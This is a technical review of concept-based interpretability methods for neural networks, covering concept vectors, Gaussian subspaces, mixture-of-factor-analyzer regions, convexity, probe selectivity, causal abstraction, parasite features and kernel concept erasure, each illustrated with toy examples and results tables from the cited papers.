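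But the vectors can overlap when the representations do not. Each vector describes how an object differs from the background in one image. Suppose a car has the same representation, (1, 1), in two images, and the background is (0, 1) in the first and (1, 0) in the second. The direction from background to car is then (1, 0) in the first image and (0, 1) in the second. A truck at (1, 0) in front of a background at (0, 0) would have the same direction as the car in the first image. This sensitivity to context is useful for finding similar images. A search with the vector for a cat beside a monitor returned other cats near monitors. It also means a cluster may reflect a type of scene rather than a variant of the concept.

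A good fit to one image is also weak evidence. A layer with a 7 × 7 grid has only 49 positions. With hundreds of channels, Cover's theorem implies that some vector can usually separate any part of the grid from the rest, whether or not that part shows a car. The model can therefore overfit, though Mikriukov and colleagues expect little overfitting because it is linear.

Mikriukov and colleagues' comparison with Net2Vec is more informative. It measured how well each method's predicted masks overlapped with the true ones. Using the best-matching cluster average for each image did about as well as Net2Vec's single vector or slightly better. Averaging all the local vectors did worse than Net2Vec. Splitting a concept helps a user see its variants and find mislabelled images, but barely improves segmentation. None of these tests involves the network's head, so they measure only the concept's presence.

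### A distribution over concept vectors

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, also fit many vectors to one concept, but their vectors vary because each is fitted to a different set of training examples. Their method, the Gaussian concept subspace, models uncertainty about the concept's direction and does not give the concept a curved boundary.

Zhao and colleagues modeled each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "motor race", as a Gaussian distribution of vectors. A language model wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative descriptions for each concept. The researchers drew 1,000 of each kind at random, passed them through the language model under study, and fitted a linear classifier to the representations of the last token. They repeated this 1,000 times to get 1,000 vectors per concept, then computed the mean and variance of each coordinate to define the Gaussian.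 They sampled new concept vectors from within one standard deviation of the mean.

Every sampled vector still defines a flat boundary. With more examples for each classifier, the vectors would move closer together, as Wenkmann and Garreau found for CAVs, and approach a single direction. The plane that contains the days of the week would not shrink to a single direction, because its extra dimensions distinguish different values of the concept. The method also would not help with the four animals, because no flat boundary separates the striped ones from the others.

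Zhao and colleagues report that the sampled vectors are more alike than the fitted ones, with cosines above 0.93 compared with roughly 0.8 to 0.9. This is largely because they sampled only within one standard deviation of the mean, which reduces the variance of a Gaussian variable to 29% of the original. If the fitted vectors have an average cosine of 0.85, that reduction alone raises the cosine between sampled vectors to about 0.95.

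The sampled vectors also classified descriptions as accurately as the fitted ones, or slightly more accurately. This may be partly because averaging many classifiers removes noise. The test also favoured the sampled vectors. Zhao and colleagues tested each fitted vector on the 8,000 descriptions left out of its training set, but they tested the sampled vectors on all 10,000 descriptions, and the 1,000 classifiers had collectively been trained on all of these.

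One experiment tested the influence of a vector for "joyful" by adding it to Llama 2 7B's representations at nine different strengths when the model was asked for angry film reviews. Another language model rated how joyful and how garbled the reviews were.

| Vector | Highest joyfulness | Garbling at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group means | 1.80 | 5.44 |
| One classifier trained on all the data | 3.02 | 5.92 |
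| Samples within 1 standard deviation | 2.98 | 4.86 |
| Samples within 3 standard deviations | 2.57 | 5.63 |
| Samples within 5 standard deviations | 2.46 | 4.77 |

*Average ratings from Zhao and colleagues. Lower is better for garbling.*

The best sampled result was about as joyful as the single classifier's and less garbled, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. However, they steered with the average of the sampled vectors, so the experiment compares two single vectors. The average of 1,000 samples should be almost the same vector whether the samples lie within one or five standard deviations. Yet at one steering strength, the joyfulness ratings for these two averages were 2.98 and 1.68. Most of that gap must be noise in the generated text or the ratings, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

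### Gaussian regions with their own subspaces

A mixture of factor analyzers does divide the representation space into regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit one to a language model's representations without using a concept set. Each region has a centre and a small set of directions in which its members vary. If a representation h belongs to region k, the model is

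h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

The vector μₖ is the region's centre, or centroid. The columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are directions of variation within the region, and z contains one coordinate for each loading. Both z and the noise ε are Gaussian, and the noise is independent in each dimension of h. The region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise. The whole layer is a weighted sum of such clouds:

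p(h) = Σ πₖ N(h | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ),

where πₖ is the share of representations that belong to region k. Rotating the loadings within their subspace leaves the covariance unchanged, so the data determine the subspace but not its individual axes.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million representations from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Every region had ten loadings. They initialized the centroids with k-means, then adjusted all the parameters to make the observed representations as probable as possible. The fitted model gives the probability that a new representation belongs to each region, as well as its coordinates within that region.

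Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. A broader concept could span several neighbouring regions. For example, "emotions" included separate regions for happiness and surprise. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours and 20% with all three, so a user cannot assume that nearby regions belong to the same concept. The number of regions a concept is split into also depends on how many regions the mixture has, since mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones.

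The mixture allows two interventions. One moves the representation towards a centroid:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ,

where α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the centroid itself). The other moves it within the region by adding a combination of the loadings:

h′ = h + Wₖz.

In the "National" region, moving towards the centroid promoted words such as "Institute", "Museum" and "Championship". One loading promoted "League" and "Football", and another promoted "Commission" and "Congress".

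Moving towards a centroid can also take the lion into the striped region, which no step along the gradient of h₁h₂ could do. If a mixture has a region centred on each animal, the user can move the lion at (1, −1) a fraction α of the way towards the tiger's centroid at (1, 1). The representation becomes (1, 2α − 1) and is in the striped region once α exceeds 0.5. The user still has to decide that the tiger's and zebra's regions together make up "stripes", because nothing in the mixture connects them.

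#### Comparisons with other representations

Shafran and colleagues tested whether parts of the mixture correspond to variables that influence the model's answers. The four variables were a place's continent, its country, the language spoken there, and a pointer to the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For each variable, they used labelled examples to select the relevant centroids and loadings, then changed only those parts of the representation and checked the model's answer.

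| Model | Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
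| | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Shafran and colleagues. The supervised subspace comes from distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace for each variable from labelled examples.*

The mixture did better than the sparse autoencoder on all eight tasks. It narrowly beat the supervised subspace on continents in both models but was far behind it on answer positions, where plain PCA also beat the mixture in Llama. In Gemma, using only the centroids left the results for places almost unchanged but cut accuracy on answer positions from 80% to 39%. The region a representation is in seems to be enough for facts about places, while the position of the answer seems to depend on where the representation lies within its region. These results are good evidence of influence because they measure the model's own answer after the change.

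In a second test, Shafran and colleagues steered the models towards randomly chosen centroids and scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. Centroids beat sparse autoencoder features and differences between group means in most settings. Their median score was roughly double that of the sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one layer. But each method had its own list of concepts, some of which may have been easier to express. The test used only the centroids, so it shows that a location is a good target for steering but doesn't show whether the subspace around it helps.

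A single direction trained specifically for steering still beat the mixtures, as did naming the concept in the prompt. In *MAxBench*, the same kind of trained direction did poorly with the smallest model, so the ranking may depend on the model and on whether the concept has many values. *MAxBench* includes mixtures of factor analyzers, but it represents each concept by the one region most closely associated with it, so it doesn't test whether several regions together cover a concept such as "animals" better than one.

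### Convex regions in trained networks

A concept made of several pieces can have almost any shape. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a much stricter rule for human concepts. He models thought as a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or weight, and argues that natural concepts are convex regions of this space. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) defines a region as convex if every point between two instances of the concept is also an instance. "Natural" concepts are roughly those that many languages have a word for and that children learn without much instruction.

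Part of Gärdenfors's evidence comes from how people divide the space of colours. He also argues that convex regions are easy to learn, because someone who has seen two examples of a concept can infer that everything between them belongs to it. Convexity also follows if people classify things by their nearest prototype, or typical example, since the points closest to any one prototype form a convex region.

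A flat boundary always produces a convex region, but some convex regions can't be separated by a single flat boundary. For example, the middle stages of a progression along a straight line form a convex region, but no single hyperplane can separate them from both ends. The region for "stripes" isn't convex, because a tiger at (1.2, 0.8) and a zebra at (−0.8, −1.2) are both striped, but the point halfway between them, (0.2, −0.2), falls among the lions. "Stripes" combines "tiger" and "zebra", which each have a convex region, with an "or". The overlap of convex regions is always convex, so combining convex concepts with "and" gives another convex concept, but combining them with "or" may not.

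Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in networks for images, body movement, speech, text and pictures of blood cells. They used two scores:

- For the Euclidean score, they took two examples that the network assigns to the same class and placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their representations. They passed these points through the rest of the network and counted the share that it assigned to the same class.
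- For the graph score, they connected each representation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two examples of a class. The score is the share of the points along the way that belong to the class. It is 1 if the two are direct neighbours and 0 if no path connects them.

The graph score allows for data on a curved surface, where a straight line would pass through empty space. The graph and Euclidean scores can differ widely for the same region. Two of the ten points on the line between the tiger and zebra above are unstriped, so the pair has a Euclidean score of 0.8. Pairs of the same animal score 1, so if this mixed pair is typical, the average for "stripes" is about 0.9 even though its region is not convex. If the tigers and zebras form tight, unconnected clusters, the graph score is about 0.5, because every mixed pair scores zero.

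Both scores were well above the level for random labels in every kind of network, and fine-tuning a pretrained network on the classes generally raised them. A linear head guarantees perfect Euclidean convexity at the last layer, because the region for a class contains the points where that class's output exceeds each of the others, and each of those comparisons defines a flat boundary. In the four-animal network, the tiger's region is the quadrant where h₁ and h₂ are both positive. The main finding is therefore the scores in earlier layers. The graph score was sometimes well below 1 even at the last layer.

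Tětková and colleagues also found that classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning were easier to recognise afterwards. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, their university's article about the version published in *Nature Communications*, Jensen (2025) presents this as a general rule that more convexity means better learning. The correlations were only 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score, so convexity accounts for about 5% or 6% of the variation between classes. The link could also have a simpler cause, since a class that already stands apart from the others is likely both to have a more convex region and to be easier to learn.

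Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how well the network agrees with people about which of three images is the odd one out. This fits Gärdenfors's view, but the finding concerns classes of everyday objects. A concept that cuts across classes, such as "stripes", can have a non-convex region even when every class region is convex.

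### The Minkowski hypothesis

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply Gärdenfors's idea to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They first used a sparse autoencoder to describe the network with 32,000 single directions, but some results didn't fit that description. For example, many directions were far from perpendicular, and the patches of a single image formed a connected, low-dimensional shape even after information about their position was removed.

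They instead propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which a patch's representation is a sum of points from several convex sets. Each point in a set is a weighted average of the set's corner points, called archetypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Only a few sets contribute to any one patch. For example, the representation of a patch showing a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a set for animals with points from sets for position and depth.

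For example, let the archetypes for animals be "cat" at (0, 0) and "rabbit" at (2, 0), and those for depth be "far" at (0, 1) and "near" at (0, 3). A patch that is three-quarters rabbit and halfway between near and far has the representation (1.5, 0) + (0, 2) = (1.5, 2). The possible sums fill a rectangle, the Minkowski sum of the two line segments. In this picture, concepts are points or regions near the archetypes rather than unbounded directions.

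Fel and colleagues argue that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different patches, produces such sums. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which lies in the convex set spanned by those vectors, and the layer then adds the outputs of its heads. The mathematics is correct, but the network computes new vectors for each image, so each image has its own convex sets and the argument doesn't show that all images share a fixed set of archetypes. The argument also covers only the output of the attention heads, to which the network adds the results of other computations.

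Fel and colleagues describe their experiments as compatible with the hypothesis rather than as proof of it, and this caution seems right. In one test, ten archetypes per image reconstructed the patches more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did, but the archetypes were fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. The archetypes also tended to be active in groups, as the hypothesis predicts if each group belongs to one set.

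In another test, straight lines between patches quickly moved away from real data, while paths that jumped from one neighbouring patch to the next stayed close to it, as they almost had to, because they were made of real data points. The straight-line result appears to conflict with the hypothesis, because a sum of convex sets is itself convex and should contain the line between any two of its points. Fel and colleagues can explain this, since different patches use different sets, which makes the layer a union of many convex pieces. But data on an ordinary curved surface would give the same result.

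If the hypothesis is correct, steering has an end point. Moving towards an archetype strengthens the concept until the representation reaches it, whereas moving along a direction eventually leads away from anything the network normally produces. Shafran and colleagues' movement towards a centroid works similarly. The hypothesis also implies that a user can't recover the separate sets from one layer's representations alone, because different sets can have the same sum. For instance, a segment of length 2 can be the sum of two parallel segments of length 1, or of parallel segments of lengths 0.5 and 1.5. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to find out which sets the network combined.

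The four animals fit the hypothesis exactly, because the square with the animals at its corners is the sum of a horizontal segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and a vertical one from (0, −1) to (0, 1). The tiger and the lion share the right end of the horizontal segment, and the tiger and the cow share the upper end of the vertical one. "Stripes" consists of two opposite corners of the square, so it does not correspond to an end of either segment. A layer can thus be a sum of convex sets and still contain a concept whose region is not convex. To find that region, a user needs labelled examples that show which corners to join.

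## Does a flexible concept classifier describe the network?

The region for "stripes" contains two opposite corners of the square, but the four-animal network never groups those corners together. Its head computes four weighted sums of h₁ and h₂ and picks the largest, and no step depends on the product h₁h₂. A kernel classifier recognises stripes perfectly in this layer only because it combines the two coordinates in a way the network doesn't. Concept gradients can't reveal this mismatch, because with q(h) = h₁h₂ the concept gradient for a tiger's own output is 1 even though the network has no variable for stripes.

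The main objection to flexible concept classifiers is that the more functions a classifier can fit, the more easily it can compute a concept from information that the layer holds for another purpose or that the network doesn't use. A TCAR score can't rule this out because it doesn't depend on the network's head.

### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe and how much from the representation. They used ELMo, a language model whose representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

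For comparison, a control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags. If "dog" draws the tag for adjectives, it is tagged as an adjective in every sentence. Random tags follow no rule, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

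| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

*Results for the first layer of ELMo, from Hewitt and Liang.*

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, though it doesn't prove that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units removed much of this capacity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, didn't help here.

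The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled the middle word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate signals, "proper noun" and "ends in s", into a category that the representation doesn't contain. If so, the probe created the category itself, as the kernel classifier does with the four animals.

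The CUB bird dataset suits this kind of control because, after the majority vote, an attribute depends only on the species, just as a control tag depends only on the word. A user could give each of the 200 species a random yes-or-no label, fit a linear and a kernel classifier, and test both on new photographs. If the kernel classifier's lead were as large for random labels as for wing colour, it would show only that the kernel classifier recognises species better. Shuffling the labels image by image, as permutation tests usually do, can't detect this. Photographs of one species then have conflicting labels, so recognising the species doesn't help, and accuracy on new photographs falls to about 50%.

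Another control is to probe a network with random weights. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained context layers with an untrained layer, the linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on what those layers had learned. By contrast, nonlinear probes of the Othello network did much worse when its weights were random.

Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its control accuracy dropped substantially on a random model. Hewitt and Liang also found that control accuracy varied with the representation, but in their case the untrained layer made memorising easier. Their linear probe's control accuracy was about 76% on the untrained layer, 71% on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second. A low control score can therefore mean that the probe is limited in what it can memorise or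 that the layer has discarded the identity of the words. Selectivity is still used as a baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as one.

### The case for the most accurate classifier

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. For a concept c and a classifier q,

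I(c; h) ≥ H(c) − loss(q),

where H(c) is the uncertainty about c before seeing h, and the loss is the classifier's average cross-entropy on new examples. If a yes-or-no concept is present half the time, H(c) is 1 bit. A linear classifier with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the layer holds at least 0.5 bits about the concept, and a kernel classifier with a loss of 0.2 bits raises the bound to 0.8. The more accurate estimate always comes from the classifier with the lower loss, however complex it is.

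Pimentel and colleagues point out that if no two inputs share a representation, one could in principle recover the input from h, so the layer contains exactly as much information about the concept as the input does. A perfect probe would then reveal something about language but nothing about the network. Similarly, a perfect stripe classifier would measure how well anyone could recognise stripes in the images, and its accuracy would be the same for every layer that keeps the images distinct, whether or not the network is trained.

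Real probes also fall short of this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. BERT appeared to hold more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. The true difference can't be negative under their assumptions, so the other six results reflect the limits of the probes and the training data. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but admit they have no definition of ease of extraction.

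A stronger argument for flexible classifiers is that the head may be nonlinear too, so a linear probe can miss information that the network uses, as it did in the small onion networks. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case when they predicted which word each word depends on grammatically. They compared a probe with two hidden layers to a bilinear probe, which is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. After they tuned both for selectivity, the first reached 92.8% accuracy and the bilinear one 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot capture some information about syntax.

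One sensible limit would be to allow only concept classifiers that the head could compute. The head of the four-animal network is linear, so it can't compute the product h₁h₂. For an early layer, the head includes many nonlinear layers and may easily be able to compute a curved concept region. Concept gradients roughly follow this rule, since q is a retrained copy of the later layers. But a head that could compute a concept may still not do so, and the concept classifier's accuracy can't show whether it does.

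### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that flexible methods can also make it meaningless to test whether a classifier describes the network by changing the concept in the representation and watching the output.

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher first picks a variable in the algorithm, such as whether the first two items are equal. An invertible function, called an alignment map, turns the representation h into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of them to the variable. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies the assigned coordinates from the second input's representation into the first's, converts the result back into a representation and passes it through the head. The network's answer should match the algorithm's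 output when the variable's value is copied in the same way. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy, and training adjusts the alignment map to raise it.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
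- Every layer gives different inputs different representations.
- In every layer, some representation leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit, in order, into the layers of the network.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. The layer keeps all inputs distinct, so the map can identify the input and compute the variable from it. After the swap, the coordinates still determine the correct answer. The inverse map can then send them to a representation for which the head outputs that answer, since one always exists. The conditions do exclude some networks, such as one whose head outputs "cow" for every picture. It fails the third condition because no representation leads to "tiger".

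A proof that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, a language model had to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another by naming the recipient. The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, and a 410-million-parameter model began to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps.

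Interchange accuracy was nevertheless perfect for randomly initialised models of every size when the alignment map was flexible. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training. A linear map scored that high only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy increased roughly as the model's own accuracy did. In a second task, which compares two pairs of vectors, flexible maps reached over 80% on a random network.

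These results are much more damaging than a proof alone, because the maps worked on unseen test examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Testing on entirely new kinds of example therefore catches some false alignments that an ordinary held-out set would miss. In the task with pairs of vectors, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50% even with the flexible map, probably because the map was too small.

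A linear map may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, while a flexible one may find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between the map's accuracy and its complexity. They find it intuitive that the linear results describe the model better, since these follow the model's learning, but say that they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

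The theorem doesn't directly cover concept regions, which involve no intervention, or concept gradients, which don't learn a map to produce the right answers. It does apply if a user tries to validate either method by training a flexible function to edit representations until the output changes as expected. Even if this succeeds, the user may learn very little about the network.

### Parasite features in linear maps

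Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear map can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other changes the output. Together, the two directions behave like a single variable with a causal effect, which the paper calls a parasite feature.

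A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let h₁ be −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman. The network ignores h₁ and uses a plural verb if h₂ is positive. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

The linear map with coordinates z₁ = h₁ and z₂ = h₂ − 2h₁ gives (−1, 1) for the man and (1, −3) for the woman. Copying the woman's z₁ into the man's sentence gives (1, 1). Converting back gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = z₂ + 2z₁ = 3, so the verb becomes plural. Copying the man's z₁ into the woman's sentence gives h₂ = −5, and the verb stays singular. The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number, although the network never reads h₁.

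Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both gender and number correctly, by rotating the whole representation and then applying a linear map to just two coordinates. Rotation alone had some effect but was much less consistent. They also prove that a linear map can create a parasite feature whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

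The second case is more plausible than the claim that women take plural verbs, because it involves a variable that researchers had actually proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for this carry, then replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked.

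Several checks suggest that this variable was a parasite. Sutter and colleagues moved representations to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed by ten along the other. The natural examples all lay in an area where the answer didn't change, so moving a sum from the "no carry" group to the "carry" group had no effect. In subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, the singular and plural examples each lay in the area that produced the matching output.

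Deleting the plane lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The plane could still have a minor role, because the drop is slightly larger than the usual variation and language models can compensate for deleted parts. The same separation between carry and no carry could also steer the answer by amounts other than ten, which is hard to reconcile with a real carry. These results don't rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model, possibly in a nonlinear form.

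A concept vector could be misleading in the same way if the direction used to detect the concept overlaps with one that changes an unrelated output, as in the lighting example for concept gradients.

### Accuracy and alignment with the concept

A linear classifier can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether a classifier needs examples of a concept to learn to detect it, using the 148 concepts, all of which were separable in training. For example, they trained a linear classifier for "horse", then collected 50 pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. A second classifier learned to tell these false positives from other pictures without horses.

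Across all concepts, the second kind of classifier detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary kind. Its vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the ordinary classifier's vector. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to occur in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on things that accompany the concept, such as pasture for horses.

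The experiment shows that high accuracy doesn't require examples of the concept. But it may overstate the reliance on background, because the first classifier was used to select the training pictures for the second. Pictures that score high on the first vector will tend to produce a second vector that points the same way, whatever the first one represents, so some of the similarity comes from the selection.

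Replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures is a more direct check. If a classifier recognises horses by the pasture, its accuracy should fall when the pasture is replaced.

| How the vector was fitted | Original pictures | Random backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
| Difference between group means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14% |
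| Matching an outline of the object | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |
| Linear classifier, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 19% |
| Outline, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 23% |

*Averages over 148 concepts, from Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. Guessing gives 50% in the two accuracy columns.*

The ordinary linear classifier dropped almost to chance. The vectors fitted to outlines of the object had the lowest accuracy on original pictures and the highest with random backgrounds, so choosing the most accurate vector on original pictures would have meant choosing one that did worse with random backgrounds. Even the best result was only 61%. Cut-out objects on random backgrounds look unnatural, which may confuse the network as well as the classifier. The last column is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of each picture the object covers, because evidence spread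 evenly over a picture would fall on the object in proportion to its size.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested only linear classifiers. A kernel classifier could use the same backgrounds and combine them in more ways, so greater accuracy on ordinary pictures would not show that it represents the concept better.

### How strong is the linear baseline?

A nonlinear method can also look good because it is compared with a poorly fitted linear one. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to fit a CAV: a linear support vector machine and the difference between the group means. They computed 30 vectors per concept and measured how much the TCAV scores varied.

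| Network | Faces | Skin lesions | ImageNet | Synthetic shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.042 → 0.000 | 0.268 → 0.111 | 0.134 → 0.047 | 0.120 → 0.123 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.149 → 0.003 | 0.314 → 0.229 | 0.127 → 0.079 | 0.132 → 0.070 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.082 → 0.000 | 0.251 → 0.123 | 0.120 → 0.040 | 0.095 → 0.106 |

*Average standard deviation of TCAV scores, support vector machine → difference between means, from Aslam and colleagues.*

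The difference between means gave steadier scores in all but two cases, both with synthetic shapes. It reduced the standard deviation from 0.162 to zero for a text classifier. This is probably because a support vector machine depends on the few examples nearest the boundary, which change with each random set of negatives, while a mean depends on all the examples.

The choice between support vector machines and differences between means can change the conclusion. Aslam and colleagues tested how neckties influenced the "not blond" class in a DenseNet trained to tell blond hair from other colours. Almost nobody with blond hair in the dataset wears a tie, so the network could use ties as a shortcut. In one late layer, the support vector machines gave an average score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.40, which would suggest no consistent effect. The differences between means gave 1.00 every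 time in that layer, and both methods did so in the last hidden layer.

Aslam and colleagues attribute the variance of TCAV scores to the choice of classifier. That choice explains much of the variance, but standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.23 remained for skin lesions. Counting signs may account for some of the rest. A score with low variance can also be wrong. In the table for the 148 concepts, the difference between means had the lowest accuracy on random backgrounds, probably because its averages include everything that usually accompanies the concept.

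Neither linear method is best everywhere. On ImageNet, scores from support vector machines usually agreed better between layers than scores from the difference between means. In one late block of a ResNet-50, agreement with the last hidden layer was 0.93 for support vector machines and 0.66 for the difference between means, where 1 indicates identical scores. Aslam and colleagues recommend support vector machines for complex datasets like this one.

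These findings weaken the comparison between TCAR and TCAV scores in the last hidden layer, where chance variation in a single fitted vector can change a TCAV score from 0 to 1. Some odd results, such as the link between crows and yellow wings, may come from how the vector was fitted rather than from the assumption that the concept is linear.

### Erasing a concept from a kernel's feature space

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether deleting the information one kernel classifier uses to detect a concept also stops other classifiers from detecting it. The paper extended a method for removing linear concept subspaces to a kernel's feature space and applied it to gender in text representations. The erasure protected against certain nonlinear classifiers, but not necessarily against those using other kernels, because no single kernel's space contained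 all the information about gender. A kernel classifier that detects a concept therefore may not capture every form in which the layer encodes it.

Suppose a one-dimensional activation h is −1 or 1, equally often, for positive examples. For negative examples, it is 0 half the time and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so an erasure method that equalises the group means of h and h² has nothing to remove. A classifier that uses only those two features can't separate the groups perfectly. But a Gaussian kernel classifier can, because the groups have no point in common.

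After erasing a concept in a feature space, a method also has to produce an ordinary representation that the head can process. In the feature space of the kernel (h · h′)², the striped animals are at (1, √2, 1) and the others at (1, −√2, 1). Setting the middle number to zero moves all four animals to (1, 0, 1). No representation maps to that point, though, because h₁² and h₂² can't both be 1 if h₁h₂ is 0. The representations that map closest to it are those on the circle h₁² + h₂² = 1, which are all equally close. If the method sends the tiger to (0.71, 0.71) and the lion to (0.71, −0.71), the stripes are as readable as before.

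For concept regions, this means that a kernel can succeed even if the network uses the concept in a different form. Several kernels can each find part of the information, and the network may depend on a part that the chosen kernel misses.

### Checks for a concept classifier

Suppose a kernel classifier recognises "black wings" in a bird network with 93% accuracy on new photographs. New photographs of crows are an easy test for a classifier fitted on other photographs of crows, just as new sentences were an easy test for alignment maps fitted on the same names. A stricter test would leave out whole species, for example by fitting the classifier on 150 species and testing it on the other 50. If that isn't practical, refitting the classifier with a random label for each species shows how much accuracy comes from recognising species.

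Researchers should also fit the same classifier to an untrained copy of the network. If it reached 90% on that copy, training would account for only three percentage points of the original accuracy. A low score would show that training made the concept easier to read from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

The linear baseline should differ only in its kernel, with the same photographs, search over settings and solver quality. Repeating the comparison with different negative examples, and with the difference between means as the linear method, shows whether the kernel's advantage is larger than the variation between linear methods.

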